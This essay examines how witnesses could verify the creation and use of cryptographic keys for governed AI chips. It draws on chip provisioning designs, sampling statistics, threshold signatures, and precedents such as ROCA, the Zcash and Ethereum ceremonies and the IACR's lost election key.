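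Organisers could measure witnesses' attention by planting errors, such as a wrong bag number on one witness's card. The trial by Dechand and colleagues suggests that this would also keep people alert. However, witnesses would have to catch 59 planted errors in a row before organisers could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5%. With four ceremonies a year, planting 59 errors would take almost 15 years at one per ceremony, but only a year and a half if each of ten witnesses were given one at every ceremony.

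Planted errors also let a dishonest operator dismiss a real mismatch as part of the test. Someone independent should therefore write and seal the list of planted errors in advance, and the ceremony should pause at any mismatch that isn't on the list. The errors should appear only on the witnesses' cards, never in the file that the HSM will sign.

An AI model could help by comparing each command in the video with the printed script and pointing out skipped steps. Lay witnesses could then check some facts that now require an expert. The model would be limited to what the cameras show, though, and the witnesses would need a reason to trust whoever supplied it. Planting errors would be a good way to measure how much it misses.

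In Estonia, researchers who reviewed recordings from an election found lapses that officials had not corrected, but they published their findings seven months after the vote. A new signing key allows time for such a review because it doesn't have to be used immediately. ICANN waited two and a half years before using KSK-2024, which gave experts time to study the footage and ask ICANN to start again if they found a problem. A quarterly signing leaves a few weeks at most, so its witnesses have to catch more of the errors during the ceremony.

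Finally, witnesses need a way to stop the ceremony. In Estonia, a technical fault prevented workers from writing the official results to a disc, so they moved the files with an employee's personal USB stick. An audience member protested, but the workers carried on. Kitcat (2014), one of the researchers, reports that members of the Electronic Voting Committee could think of no circumstances in which they wouldn't go ahead with the system.

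An objection after the event may achieve little. In June 2025 the election observer Märt Põder complained that an official website had published a false statement about an audit of the 2023 election. The Supreme Court of Estonia (2025) held that the National Electoral Committee could order a correction, but that an observer had no right to make the committee investigate. The Court didn't decide whether the statement was false.

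A witness's right to stop the ceremony would need limits. People in the fingerprint experiment rejected about one in 200 matching pairs in the PGP word format. If ten witnesses made such errors independently, at least one would wrongly object to about 5% of correct hashes. Some witnesses might also make false objections deliberately. Bernhard and colleagues warn that attackers could recruit voters to discredit an election by reporting false problems. An objection should therefore pause the ceremony for a second comparison and be recorded in the script, and the ceremony should end only if the mismatch remains. Participants in the ballot and fingerprint experiments couldn't stop anything, so the results don't show how often people would use such a right.

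Organisers also have to allow time for a pause. In 2020 ICANN could wait for a locksmith because its deadline was still weeks away. If the organisers of a chip ceremony schedule it for the day before the old firmware expires, pausing for a witness's objection would mean shutting down a million chips.

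## What could witnesses confirm when chips are made and given their keys?

Pausing to investigate a mismatch is practical at a ceremony for a single key, but a million governed chips need a million private keys, which factories would create on automated lines. Even at one minute per chip, ceremonies for the whole fleet would take almost two years around the clock. Chip makers also keep visitors out of their factories to protect trade secrets, so there are no public seats like those in El Segundo. Witnesses could watch only a few steps and follow only a few chips, so organisers would have to choose those steps and chips carefully.

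### How a chip gets its private key

Two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, show how provisioning works. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip, and Caliptra is a security module that companies build into larger processors. *Part III* of the flexHEG reports (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions both as projects that an internationally trusted design could build on.

A foundry makes chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and tests them. Another company usually then cuts up the wafer, packages the chips and tests them again. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes a process in which the first tester writes an identifier into each chip's fuses, which are bits of memory that can be written once but not erased. The chips can then travel locked to the packaging company, where test equipment unlocks each one with a password-like token and loads the provisioning software. The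 chip checks the software's signature before running it, and is then ready to receive its secret.

If the factory injects the secret, a server with an HSM generates it, encrypts it so that only the intended chip can read it, and sends it to that chip. The chip can also generate its own secret from an internal source of randomness. A third method uses a seed, a random number from which the private key can be calculated. The chip's supplier puts a different seed in each chip and gives the device maker a copy, so the maker can calculate the same key and prepare the certificate in advance.

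Petrie and Aarne's technical flexHEG report also discusses deriving the key from physical variation. No two chips are exactly alike, so a circuit can measure its own small irregularities and turn the measurements into a key on demand. The measurements could include the electrical properties of a mesh in the wall of the enclosure. Drilling through the mesh would change the measurements and so destroy the key.

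| Method | Who could copy the key in the factory | Source of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Injected | Anyone who controls the server | The factory's HSM |
| Generated inside the chip | Nobody, if the chip follows its published design | The chip's own generator |
| Calculated from a shared seed | Anyone who sees the list of seeds | The chip supplier's generator |
| Derived from physical variation | Nobody, if the chip follows its published design | Accidents of manufacture |

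Richardson (2026), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, writes that injecting a key generated outside the chip makes good randomness easier to ensure, but also makes the factory's equipment a more attractive target. A key generated inside the chip never has to leave it, but the chip's random number generator may be poor, and nobody can verify it. In one case Richardson cites, a survey of public keys exposed bad randomness and led to a successful attack on the private keys.

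The toy RSA key in the first section shows how a survey can do this. Its public number was 33, or 3 × 11. If a second device with the same poor generator produced 39, or 3 × 13, anyone could find the shared factor, 3, and work out both private keys. Computers can find a shared factor quickly even when the numbers are far too large to factor separately. Publishing the chips' public keys would therefore let outsiders discover some careless mistakes, but not a generator that an insider had rigged to produce keys that look random to everyone else.

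Generating keys inside each chip helps witnesses mainly because they then have to confirm that the chip's circuits and software never let the key out. A laboratory can check that on a sample of chips, even months later. If the factory injects the keys instead, witnesses have to confirm that nobody copied any of a million secrets, even though copying leaves no trace.

### Certificates and public lists

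The chip then sends out its public key for certification. In OpenTitan's process, the chip attaches a tag calculated with a secret it shares with the factory's server, so that the server certifies only keys from real chips. An HSM signs the certificate, and the server sends a copy to a registry, which also lists any certificates the maker later cancels.

OpenTitan's designers don't rely on the foundry or the packaging company to keep secrets, but they assume the two companies won't collude to defeat the check on where a public key came from. A government with both companies on its territory could order them to collude.

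CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* puts the HSM on an isolated network in the factory. It doesn't explain how to secure this equipment, so organisers would have to write that part of a witness's script themselves. The guide does describe a series of states that a Caliptra chip goes through, which are recorded in fuses and can't be reversed. In some of the test states, engineers can examine and control the chip's internals through debugging connections, most of which close before it ships. A lay witness could read a sampled chip's state from a screen and confirm that it had left testing.

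Manufacturers commonly keep their root key offline and use a subordinate key to certify devices, as certificate authorities do for websites. Witnesses could attend the creation of the root key, as BDO's staff did in Utah. But if a manufacturer made a million chips a year, the subordinate key would have to sign a certificate about every 30 seconds, so it would have to stay active, as DigiNotar's keys did. An intruder who controlled the server could then have the HSM certify chips that didn't exist.

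Richardson suggests asking a manufacturer how many devices each subordinate key certifies before the manufacturer retires it. With a limit of 50,000, a million chips would need 20 subordinate keys. Witnesses could attend 20 ceremonies, and the theft of one key would cast doubt on 5% of the fleet instead of all of it.

Certification can also happen outside the chip factory. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal and colleagues) describes an arrangement in which the company that builds the chips installs the secrets, but the buyer certifies the public keys when the chips arrive. For governed chips, an international body could take the buyer's role in its own building. The maker could then no longer issue identities to chips that didn't exist, and witnesses could attend without seeing any trade secrets. However, the maker could still keep copies of the secrets it had installed.

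Other devices also need a way to look up a chip's public key. According to Petrie and Aarne, the manufacturer would normally supply a list of keys, and Nvidia already supports such lookups for checking attestations on computers without a network connection. For international use, they suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that third parties can compare them. If the manufacturer listed a key for a chip that doesn't exist, that key would be missing from the other lists.

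Comparing the monitoring parties' lists of keys works only if each party reads the keys from the chips with its own equipment. If they all copied the factory's file, their lists would match even if the file was false. The lists also can't show whether someone has copied a chip's private key.

The lists would be small enough for a person to compare at home on a laptop. Caliptra gives each chip two certificates, one of which has a 4,627-byte signature designed to resist quantum computers. A million of these signatures would take up 4.6 gigabytes, not much more than the footage from one camera at ICANN's ceremony in August 2026. Chip makers may object that the lists would show competitors how many chips they had made. Publishing hashes instead of keys wouldn't prevent this, because anyone could still count the hashes.

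### Installing the rule signers' keys

Each chip also needs a list of the rule signers' public keys, and anyone who could change that list could take control of the rules. Richardson distinguishes replacing a key from adding or removing one. Adding keys may be the hardest change to notice, because the chip would still accept genuine updates from the real signers. In the invented example, an insider who added four of his own keys could meet the four-signature requirement alone.

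OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* shows how a factory can protect such a list. The factory writes the public keys into eight slots in the chip's fuses, adds a hash of the whole set, and locks that part of the memory. Each time the chip starts, it recalculates the hash before using any key. A separate record stays unlocked so that the chip can later mark a key as revoked.

This step suits lay witnesses because every chip should have the same list of signers, which a single hash can identify. Witnesses could carry the hash on a card and compare it with the one that a machine reads from each sampled chip. A doctored chip could report the right hash and use a different list, so a laboratory would also have to examine the fuses of some chips directly. Testing whether a chip accepts a file with four genuine signatures would show that it has the signers' keys, but not that it has no others.

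*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes that the public keys for checking licences be built into the circuit, so that nobody could write the wrong ones after manufacture. The same approach would work for the rule signers' keys. All chips made with the same masks, the templates for printing circuits, would then have the same keys, so detailed images of a few chips would show whether the keys were right.

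The drawback is that nobody could replace a key after a theft or an accident. If one of the five rule signers lost a private key in a fire, all four remaining signers would have to sign, so any one of them could stop all million chips by refusing.

### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose other safeguards for production besides the cameras and bloc representatives mentioned in the first section. Where possible, the machines that make guarantee processors would produce only the standard design unless a representative authorised another. An organisation other than the maker would test every guarantee processor at a randomly chosen facility. Chips would travel between facilities in tamper-evident packaging.

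Specialists would test about one finished device in a thousand by feeding it unusual inputs, checking that tampering triggers its self-disabling mechanism, and comparing detailed images of its circuits with the approved design. Customers would receive a random selection of the other devices.

Each bloc would need five people to keep a representative at each post at all times, because a year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,800 of them. The representatives would mostly see closed machines. Richardson warns that a line with human workers is open to bribery, while attacks on a fully automated line are hard to notice. Representatives may deter a worker from taking a bribe, but they can't see whether someone has changed the instructions inside a machine.

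Random assignment protects against a corrupt testing facility, but the protection is stronger when chips are assigned separately than in batches. Suppose there are four facilities and an insider controls one of them. If the organisers assign each chip separately, ten doctored chips have about a one in a million chance of all going to the corrupt facility. If the ten are in a single batch and the organisers assign whole batches, the chance is one in four. Random deliveries similarly limit how many doctored chips reach any one buyer. If 1,000 chips in a fleet of a million were doctored, a buyer of 10,000 would receive only about ten of them.

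Aarne and Petrie would make the whole procedure public, because the main attackers they have in mind are the participating states, which would know how it worked anyway. They would also reward teams, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways to defeat it.

They think it would be extremely difficult to get even a few bad chips through all these layers. That seems reasonable if the layers are independent, but a government that controlled the factory, its staff and its suppliers could weaken several at once.

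Rival blocs could also rely less on watching each other's factories. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that has two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and locks if their outputs differ. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor, and other countries would need to trust only that the blocs weren't working together. This design would cost more, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the processors. Either bloc might also be able to sabotage the other's chips by deliberately making its own processor's output differ.

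### How many bad chips would a sample catch?

If a share p of the chips is sampled and n chips are bad, each bad chip has a 1 − p chance of staying out of the sample, so all of them stay out with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad chip is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula, although their footnote mistakenly calls it the chance that the sample includes none.

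If one chip in a thousand is sampled and 1,000 chips are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad chip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. This assumes the laboratory recognises every bad chip it examines. If it recognises only half, the effective sampling rate halves and the chance falls to 39%.

| Bad chips | Share sampled | Bad chips recognised when examined | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
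| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | All | 1% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | All | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | All | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Half | 39% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | All | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 3 in 100 | All | 95% |

To save money, Aarne and Petrie suggest doing the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, on only some of the sampled chips. If the laboratory imaged a tenth of the sample, it would have less than a 10% chance of catching any of 1,000 chips whose altered circuits showed up only in the images.

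A larger sample would be expensive. For a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100 bad chips in a fleet of a million, inspectors would have to examine about 3% of the fleet, or 30,000 chips. Examining a chip this closely usually means taking it apart. If each chip cost $30,000, the sample would use up $900 million worth of chips, not including laboratory fees. The ballot audit in an earlier section needed only 59 ballots because changing the winner required errors on at least 5% of all ballots, while even a thousand bad chips would be only 0.1% of the fleet.

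Whether this is good enough depends on how many chips the attacker needs to doctor. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* aims to stop the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. If an attacker had to doctor that many, a sample of one in a thousand would miss them all only about once in 22,000 attempts. But Aarne and Petrie note that stealing a powerful model from inside the system may take only one compromised device, which the sample would miss 999 times out of 1,000.

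No sample is large enough to detect copied keys, because copying a key doesn't change the chip.

### Jobs for lay witnesses

If the maker produced a million chips a year, lay witnesses could manage a sample of one in a thousand, which would average fewer than three chips a day.

Witnesses could start by choosing a sample of chips. Each evening the maker would publish the identifiers and public keys of that day's chips, while the chips stayed in a sealed room. The witnesses would then roll dice in public, as in Colorado's election audits, and a published program would use the result to select the chips. The list has to be published before the roll, like Colorado's voting records, because an insider who knew the result could arrange the list to keep bad chips out of the sample. An insider could still leave a bad chip off the list entirely, but its key would then also be missing from the public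 lists, and other devices would reject its signatures.

The witnesses would next accompany the sample to the laboratory, since an insider could replace a doctored chip with an honest one on the way. Seals alone are weak protection, as the New Jersey voting machines showed, so at least two witnesses should stay with the sample. A witness can also give the chip a random number to sign with its own key before it leaves the factory, and a new one at the laboratory. If both signatures match the public key on the list, it is probably the same chip. An insider who had copied the key could load it into an honest chip and pass this check, so the witnesses would still have to watch the sample.

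Specialists would have to do the rest, but they needn't all work for the same laboratory. Petrie and Aarne suggest an open-source design for the guarantee processor, which wouldn't reveal the design of the AI chip beside it. The laboratory could publish its images of the guarantee processor, and experts in rival countries could compare them with the published design. Organisers could also hide a few altered chips in the sample to find out how many the laboratory recognises. These would cost far more than a wrong number on a witness's card, so organisers could use fewer of them, and their estimate of the laboratory's detection rate would be rougher.

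Researchers have extracted signing keys from secure processors already in use, so a chip that was given its keys securely can still be compromised later. Aarne and Petrie don't expect the first enclosures to be perfectly tamper-proof, and propose a register of chips and their owners, with random inspections at data centres. Chips could log when they were switched off, and inspectors would ask owners to explain those periods, which would make it harder to tamper with a chip in secret.

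Failed chips would go to a trusted facility for destruction. Lay witnesses could attend and check each chip's identifier against the register. If the maker reported 500 failures and only 480 chips arrived, the other 20 might still be running somewhere with valid certificates.

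## How could the keys that sign the rules be created so that outsiders trust them?

Even chips from a perfect factory would accept any rules with enough valid signatures. In the invented example, whoever controls four of the five rule-signing keys controls all one million chips. There are few enough of these keys that people can watch each one being created. How much the witnesses must trust without checking depends on whether the signers share one key, divide one key among themselves, or each create their own.

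### One key, a divided key or five keys

The five signers could share a single HSM that works only when four of them insert their smart cards. This is joint custody, as in ICANN's three-card rule. The chips would have only one signature to check. But the whole key would exist inside one device, in one country, and the cards would control only who could activate it. Witnesses would have to believe that the device chose an unpredictable key, that nobody copied it, and that nobody would bypass the cards. *REACTIVE*, a paper by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira on who should hold the keys to electronic elections, adds that if the only HSM breaks, the key is lost, but a backup gives thieves a second target.

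With distributed key generation, the whole private key never exists in one place. A toy version with three holders uses remainders after division by 23. Each holder chooses a secret number and publishes the remainder of 2 raised to that power. Secrets of 3, 5 and 2 give 8, 9 (the remainder of 32) and 4. Multiplying these gives 288, and its remainder, 12, is the joint public key. The matching private key is 3 + 5 + 2 = 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 also leaves 12. With numbers of realistic size, nobody could work out the private key from the public one. The holders never add up their secrets. They sign together, each using their own.

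This simple version requires all three holders to take part, but a small group can easily relax that rule. If three holders sit round a table and each gives a copy of their secret to the person on their left, any two have all three secrets. Larger groups need a more elaborate threshold protocol, in which the holders send each other encrypted shares and have to be present together or return for several rounds. Benaloh and colleagues write that the simple version fits in a dozen lines of code, which an expert could read during the ceremony, but that even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing the threshold version there.

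A dishonest holder can take control of the group's key by publishing last. In the toy example, the third holder could wait until the others had published 8 and 9. He wants the group's private key to be 7, which corresponds to the public key 13, so he publishes 12. The product 8 × 9 × 12 = 864 leaves a remainder of 13, and he alone knows the group's private key. The usual remedy is to make every holder either publish a hash of their number before seeing the others or prove that they know the secret behind it. Benaloh and colleagues found that a published threshold protocol for elections, which came with a security proof, allowed a similar attack when most of the holders were dishonest. The honest holder's checks would all succeed and the record would look normal, so witnesses would have seen nothing wrong.

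In the third design, each signer has a separate key and the chip counts the signatures. Petrie and Aarne set out the procedure in a short program. The chip computes the hash of the new firmware and checks the signatures, ignoring any from unrecognized signers and any second signature from the same signer. It accepts the firmware once it has counted enough valid signatures.

Because the chip applies the threshold, the signers don't need to share a room, device or software. Each can create its key in its own capital, on equipment it chooses, in front of witnesses it invites. The design also works with any signature scheme, including the quantum-resistant ones that Petrie and Aarne recommend, whose keys are harder to split among holders.

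| Design, with four of five required | What a witness must believe | What one leaking device gives away |
|---|---|---|
| One key under joint custody | The device is sound, nobody copied the key, and nobody can get round the cards | Control of every chip |
| One key divided from the start | The protocol is sound, and at least two holders kept their shares safe | One share |
| Five separate keys | The chips have the right public keys, and at least two signers kept their private keys safe | One key |

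If a rule needs k of n signatures, n − k + 1 safe keys are enough to prevent misuse. When four of five signatures are required, two safe keys are enough. A country that has kept its own key safe therefore needs only one other signer to have done the same. An outsider without a key has to trust two of the five signers to have kept theirs safe, but can choose which two.

Witnesses at each signer's ceremony would still have to confirm that the new public key belongs to that signer. They could roll dice and ask the signer to sign the resulting number. A valid signature would prove that the signer had the matching private key. The signer could then publish the public key in its official gazette so that anyone could compare it with the list in the chips.

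### Why a watched key can still be weak

A key can be weak even if the procedure was good and the device was certified. In October 2017 researchers announced that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had been creating weak RSA keys since at least 2012, a flaw they named ROCA. *Public disclosure*, a notice from the CRoCS security research centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, reports that the affected devices included some certified under FIPS 140-2 and under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products.

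The chips' random number generators worked properly, but the software that turned random numbers into the two prime factors of an RSA key gave every factor the same hidden structure. Simple division reveals one trace of this structure. The public number of an ordinary RSA key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10 when divided by 11, but an affected key always leaves 1 or 10.

An attacker who knew the structure could calculate the private key from the public key alone. For a 2048-bit key, this would have cost at most about $40,000 in rented computing. If all five rule signers had used such chips, calculating the four keys needed to control a million AI chips would have cost at most about $160,000, roughly the price of five AI chips at $30,000 each.

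Estonia had put the affected chips in its identity cards, which people use to sign documents and vote online. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) reports that 760,000 cards needed an update. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) says that the authorities blocked these cards on 3 November and issued new certificates, and that officials knew of no identity theft.

A witness watching one of these chips create a key would have seen a certified device and a correct procedure. The researchers discovered the flaw by statistically analysing many public keys from smart cards, without taking any chip apart. Rule signers could copy this method if, months before the ceremony, each used its chosen model of HSM to create 100,000 throwaway keys and published them for anyone to analyse. That could have exposed ROCA, but it would miss a deliberately hidden weakness, as would the surveys of chip keys in the previous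 section.

Signers can also protect each other by choosing different equipment. CRoCS found no weakness in elliptic-curve keys made on the same Infineon chips. If three of the five signers had used RSA on those chips and the other two had used elliptic curves, an attacker would have obtained only three of the four keys needed.

### Contributing randomness instead of watching

At some ceremonies, each participant contributes a secret number, so nobody has to trust a single device to choose the whole secret. The method became well known through Zcash, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom and how much. Zcash checks hidden payments with mathematical proofs, which in its early versions depended on a set of public numbers calculated from a secret. Anyone who knew the secret could create counterfeit coins undetected. It had no legitimate use once the public numbers existed, so the company behind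 Zcash called it "toxic waste" and arranged for it never to exist in one place.

In October 2016, six people in six locations each created a part of the secret, used that part to calculate some of the public numbers, and then destroyed it. An attacker would have needed all six parts to reconstruct the secret, so one honest participant was enough to protect it. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* calls the six "Witnesses", although they also bought new computers, removed the radios before switching the computers on, and passed messages on discs that nobody could overwrite. The account acknowledges that outsiders cannot rule out that all six colluded and staged the videos.

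Peter Todd, a software developer who had been sceptical of the ceremony, took part by driving across British Columbia with his computer in a foil-lined box. He later dismissed it as "security theater". In *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*, Todd explains that all six participants started their computers from copies of the same disc. It contained hundreds of megabytes of software that nobody had fully checked, built with a compiler released only the day before.

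Todd had no evidence that the disc was malicious, but even a small chance that it was would greatly increase the risk. If each of six participants had an independent 20% chance of failing to keep their part secret, the chance that all six failed would be about 1 in 16,000. A 1% chance of a malicious disc would raise that to more than 1 in 100, and adding a thousand participants who used the same disc wouldn't bring it below 1 in 100.

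Zcash replaced the public numbers in 2018, using a protocol that made it easier to include independent participants. The old protocol required everyone to stay available throughout, which kept the group small. In the new one, participants take turns. Each multiplies the existing secret by a new one without learning the existing secret, publishes the resulting public numbers with a proof that they followed the rules, and leaves. For example, secrets of 3, 5 and 2 would produce 30, but someone who lacked any one of them couldn't calculate the product.

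The Sapling ceremony had two phases, with 87 contributions to the first and more than 90 to the second, and each phase needed only one honest contributor to be secure. Electric Coin Company's *Completion of the Sapling MPC* reports that participants used a much wider range of computers and operating systems than in 2016. One participant wrote his own version of the software. Two others took radioactive material up in a plane and used it to generate random numbers.

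Ethereum, another cryptocurrency, opened the process to almost anyone. It needed public numbers for KZG commitments, a method that helps it handle more transactions. The Ethereum Foundation (2023) announced the ceremony as a "public ritual". It ran for 208 days that year and drew 141,416 contributions (Ethereum Foundation, 2024). People could contribute through a website or with independently written programs in several languages. The complete record is 242 megabytes, and anyone can check that each contribution builds on the one before.

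Fewer people took part than there were contributions, because many contributions came from linked accounts with a single owner. Repeat contributions did no harm but added little protection, since a computer that leaks one secret will probably leak the next. The Foundation also accepted 14 special contributions with unusual sources of randomness, including a satellite, the noise of Sydney and a chemical explosion. These may have added more security than thousands of contributions made through the website, because a fault in the website's software wouldn't have affected them.

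Contributing gives people a kind of assurance that watching can't. Someone who chose an unpredictable number on a trustworthy computer and then deleted it knows that the combined secret is safe, whatever the other 141,415 contributors did. A visitor to El Segundo can't know that about the root key. But most people can't inspect the software they use. Benaloh and colleagues observe that members of the public who help hold election keys usually just press the buttons they are told to press, on equipment from a single supplier. Such a participant provides a secret but can see no more of what happens to it than an ordinary witness can.

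### When the protocol is wrong

While preparing a conference talk on 1 March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, an engineer at the Zcash company, noticed a mistake in the paper on which Zcash had based its proofs. Gabizon (2019) explains in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that the earlier paper's method produced unnecessary numbers that should have stayed secret. Anyone who had them could turn a valid proof of one statement into an apparently valid proof of another, and so create unlimited counterfeit coins.

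The participants in 2016 calculated these numbers as the protocol required, and the organisers published them in the ceremony's record. An attacker could therefore have made counterfeit coins even if all six participants were honest and destroyed their parts of the secret. People watching the ceremony couldn't have noticed the flaw without finding the mistake in the paper.

*Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019) reports that only four people knew about the flaw until Zcash switched to its new system on 28 October. The public learned of it in February 2019. The company had seen no sign of counterfeiting but couldn't rule it out. Before the disclosure, it had taken the record offline and, according to Sophos (2019), pretended that someone had deleted it by accident. Andrew Miller, a participant in the 2016 ceremony, said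 the danger would have been much greater if the organisers had distributed the record better.

Secrecy would have been a poor defence, even though this result is uncomfortable for anyone who recommends publishing everything. The paper was public, and an attacker who found the mistake could have saved a copy of the record before it disappeared. It is safer to have experts attack the protocol before the ceremony, when a mistake would only cause a delay.

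Expert review can fail too. A later version of Zcash, which needed no secret and therefore no ceremony, had another counterfeiting flaw from May 2022 until the beginning of June 2026. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that leading cryptographers had missed it despite years of scrutiny. Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with the help of Opus 4.8, an AI model released by Anthropic the day before. Organisers of a chip ceremony should have the latest AI models check the protocol and software for flaws well in advance, since attackers will use the same models on anything the organisers publish.

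### Which chip keys could people create this way?

Zcash and Ethereum could destroy their secrets because nobody needed them again. Rule signers need their private keys every three months, and a chip maker's certifying key may have to sign twice a minute. A ceremony that ends with nobody knowing the secret can't produce either kind of key. Such a ceremony could produce the public numbers needed for proofs like those in Zcash, if engineers wanted chips to prove facts about a training run without revealing the model.

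The same principle would suit a key that must sign only once. Petrie and Aarne discuss a minimal version of the rules that nobody could revoke, so that chip owners would always keep some use of their chips. The signers could create a joint key, sign this version, and then each destroy their share. If even one of them really did so, nobody could sign a second version. But the signers also couldn't fix a security flaw in the first, a drawback Petrie and Aarne note for any irrevocable version.

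Witnesses could still add randomness to a key that remains in use. In the toy arithmetic, the HSM first generates a secret of 3 and publishes 8. A witness then gives it a secret of 5, whose public number is 9, and the HSM adds the two secrets. The new public key should be the remainder of 8 × 9, which is 3, and the audience can check this. A manufacturer who had predicted the HSM's own secret wouldn't know the witness's. But the HSM would hold the whole key and could still leak it. This simple method works for elliptic-curve keys, but not for RSA.

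*A Touch of Evil* (2017) describes a stronger arrangement, in which several chips create a key together and must all take part in each signature. As long as one chip is uncompromised, nobody can forge a signature, even if an attacker controls the other chips and the computer that connects them. A rule signer could buy three chips from makers in three rival countries and put them on one circuit board. The signer would then have its own key, as in the separate-keys design, without having to trust any one manufacturer.

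Making thousands of lay contributors permanent key holders would be impractical. If all of them had to sign, one lost key would stop the updates. Even a lower threshold would require thousands of people to return every three months.

### How many signatures should a chip require?

Requiring more signatures makes misuse harder but deadlock more likely. Suppose each of the five signers has a 10% chance of being corrupt, meaning it would sign rules the others hadn't agreed on or let a thief do so. Each also has a 5% chance of being unavailable when an update is due. If the signers are independent and the chip requires four signatures, the chance of misuse is 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.046%. The chance that at least two signers are unavailable, blocking the update, is 1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or 2.3%.

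| Signatures required | Misuse, independent signers | Misuse, if three signers act as one | Deadlock at one update | At least one deadlock in four updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 10% | 0.12% | 0.5% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 22.6% | 64% |

With these numbers, requiring four signatures instead of three cuts the risk of misuse by a factor of almost 19 and raises the risk of deadlock by about the same factor. Requiring five brings the risk of misuse close to zero, but the signers would probably miss at least one update a year. Some absences are short, so signers who started work a month before the old firmware expired could often wait for a missing colleague. The next section discusses the separate problem of a signer who is present but refuses to sign.

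States are unlikely to be independent signers. Allies share intelligence and buy equipment from the same companies, and a powerful state can put pressure on a weaker one. The table's third column shows the case where three of the five signers are such close allies that they are either all corrupt, with the same 10% chance, or all honest. A rule requiring three signatures then gives no more protection than a single signer. If the rule requires four, misuse is about 40 times more likely than it would be with five independent signers.

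One flaw in shared equipment could expose all five keys at once, whatever the threshold (see the first section). A single event can also keep several signers away at once. The pandemic kept ICANN's officers at home in 2020, and a war could do the same to the signers of chip rules.

The 10% is also only a guess, and it wouldn't stay constant, because a government is most tempted to break an agreement on AI during a crisis, when others face the same temptation. The figures are useful for comparing thresholds, but not as forecasts. The choice of signers probably matters more than whether the chip requires three or four of them. With a threshold of four, at least two signers should come from outside any one alliance and use equipment from different suppliers.

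### A lost key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) lost the result of an election because it had chosen the highest possible threshold for decrypting it. The association was electing three directors and four officers with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts each vote. Three trustees each held a private key, and decrypting the result required all three keys. The IACR chose this threshold so that no two trustees could secretly read people's votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, collusion had seemed a much greater risk than the association locking itself out.

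Voting ended on 16 November. Two trustees provided their parts of the decryption, but the third, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", declared the election void and held another from 21 November to 20 December, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. Yung resigned as a trustee. The association announced that any two of the three keys would be enough in future, and that trustees would have clearer written procedures for looking after their keys.

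If each trustee had a 5% chance of losing a key, the new threshold would reduce the chance of deadlock from 14% to 0.7%. If each also had a 10% chance of being corrupt, the new threshold would raise the chance of a successful conspiracy from 0.1% to 2.8%. That is a reasonable trade-off for an association whose members had just had to vote twice. The loss was at least obvious, because the election's public page showed which trustee hadn't provided a part.

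The association could ask its members to vote again, but the owners of a million chips would have no such remedy. Petrie and Aarne's design allows an update to change the list of signers. If an update needed only four of the five signatures, the four remaining signers could replace a lost key, provided they did so before anyone lost a second one. If it needed all five, they could not replace the lost key without a signature from that same key. Unless the signer had a backup, all million chips would stop when their current firmware expired.

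## What could witnesses confirm when the rules on the chips change?

The signers create their keys once but use them for as long as the chips are in service. In the invented example, they sign new firmware every three months, which is much like ICANN's schedule. IANA scheduled ICANN's November 2025 ceremony seven weeks before the quarter it covered. Anyone with the public keys can check the signatures later, so outsiders can verify most of a rule change without attending. But they can't rule out that the signers also signed a second version and kept it secret.

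### How a chip accepts new rules

A chip accepts new firmware once it counts enough valid signatures. Petrie and Aarne add that the threshold can depend on the type of change. New firmware might need a supermajority, for example, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a fixed range.

An update can also change the list of signers. If it added four new signers and left the threshold at four signatures, the new signers could pass any rule without the original five. A lay witness can compare the list with last quarter's in a minute if the organisers keep it in a separate file.

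New rules achieve little if chip owners can ignore them. This doesn't matter for chips that only report on their work, because each report includes the version of the rules. Chips that enforce rules need a deadline for updating them. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, each update has a limited lifetime, tracked by a clock inside the device. Petrie and Aarne would instead use renewable licences, like those in the first section, each specifying the oldest firmware version it will work with.

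If a licence lasts three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but make more work for data centres, especially those that keep their chips off the internet. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences to these chips through data diodes, which are one-way links that let nothing leak out. They also warn about chips that measure time by counting their own processing cycles, because an owner could leave such a chip idle and save up the permitted use for later.

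The chip must also prevent a return to old rules. Rollback protection does this by storing a version number in secure memory and blocking firmware with a lower one. Without it, an owner could install the new rules, prove it to an inspector and then switch back. A state could still gain by secretly installing the new version later than everyone else, because until then it alone could do what the new rules forbid. The expiry date limits how long that advantage lasts.

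### Vetoes, hostages and secret extensions

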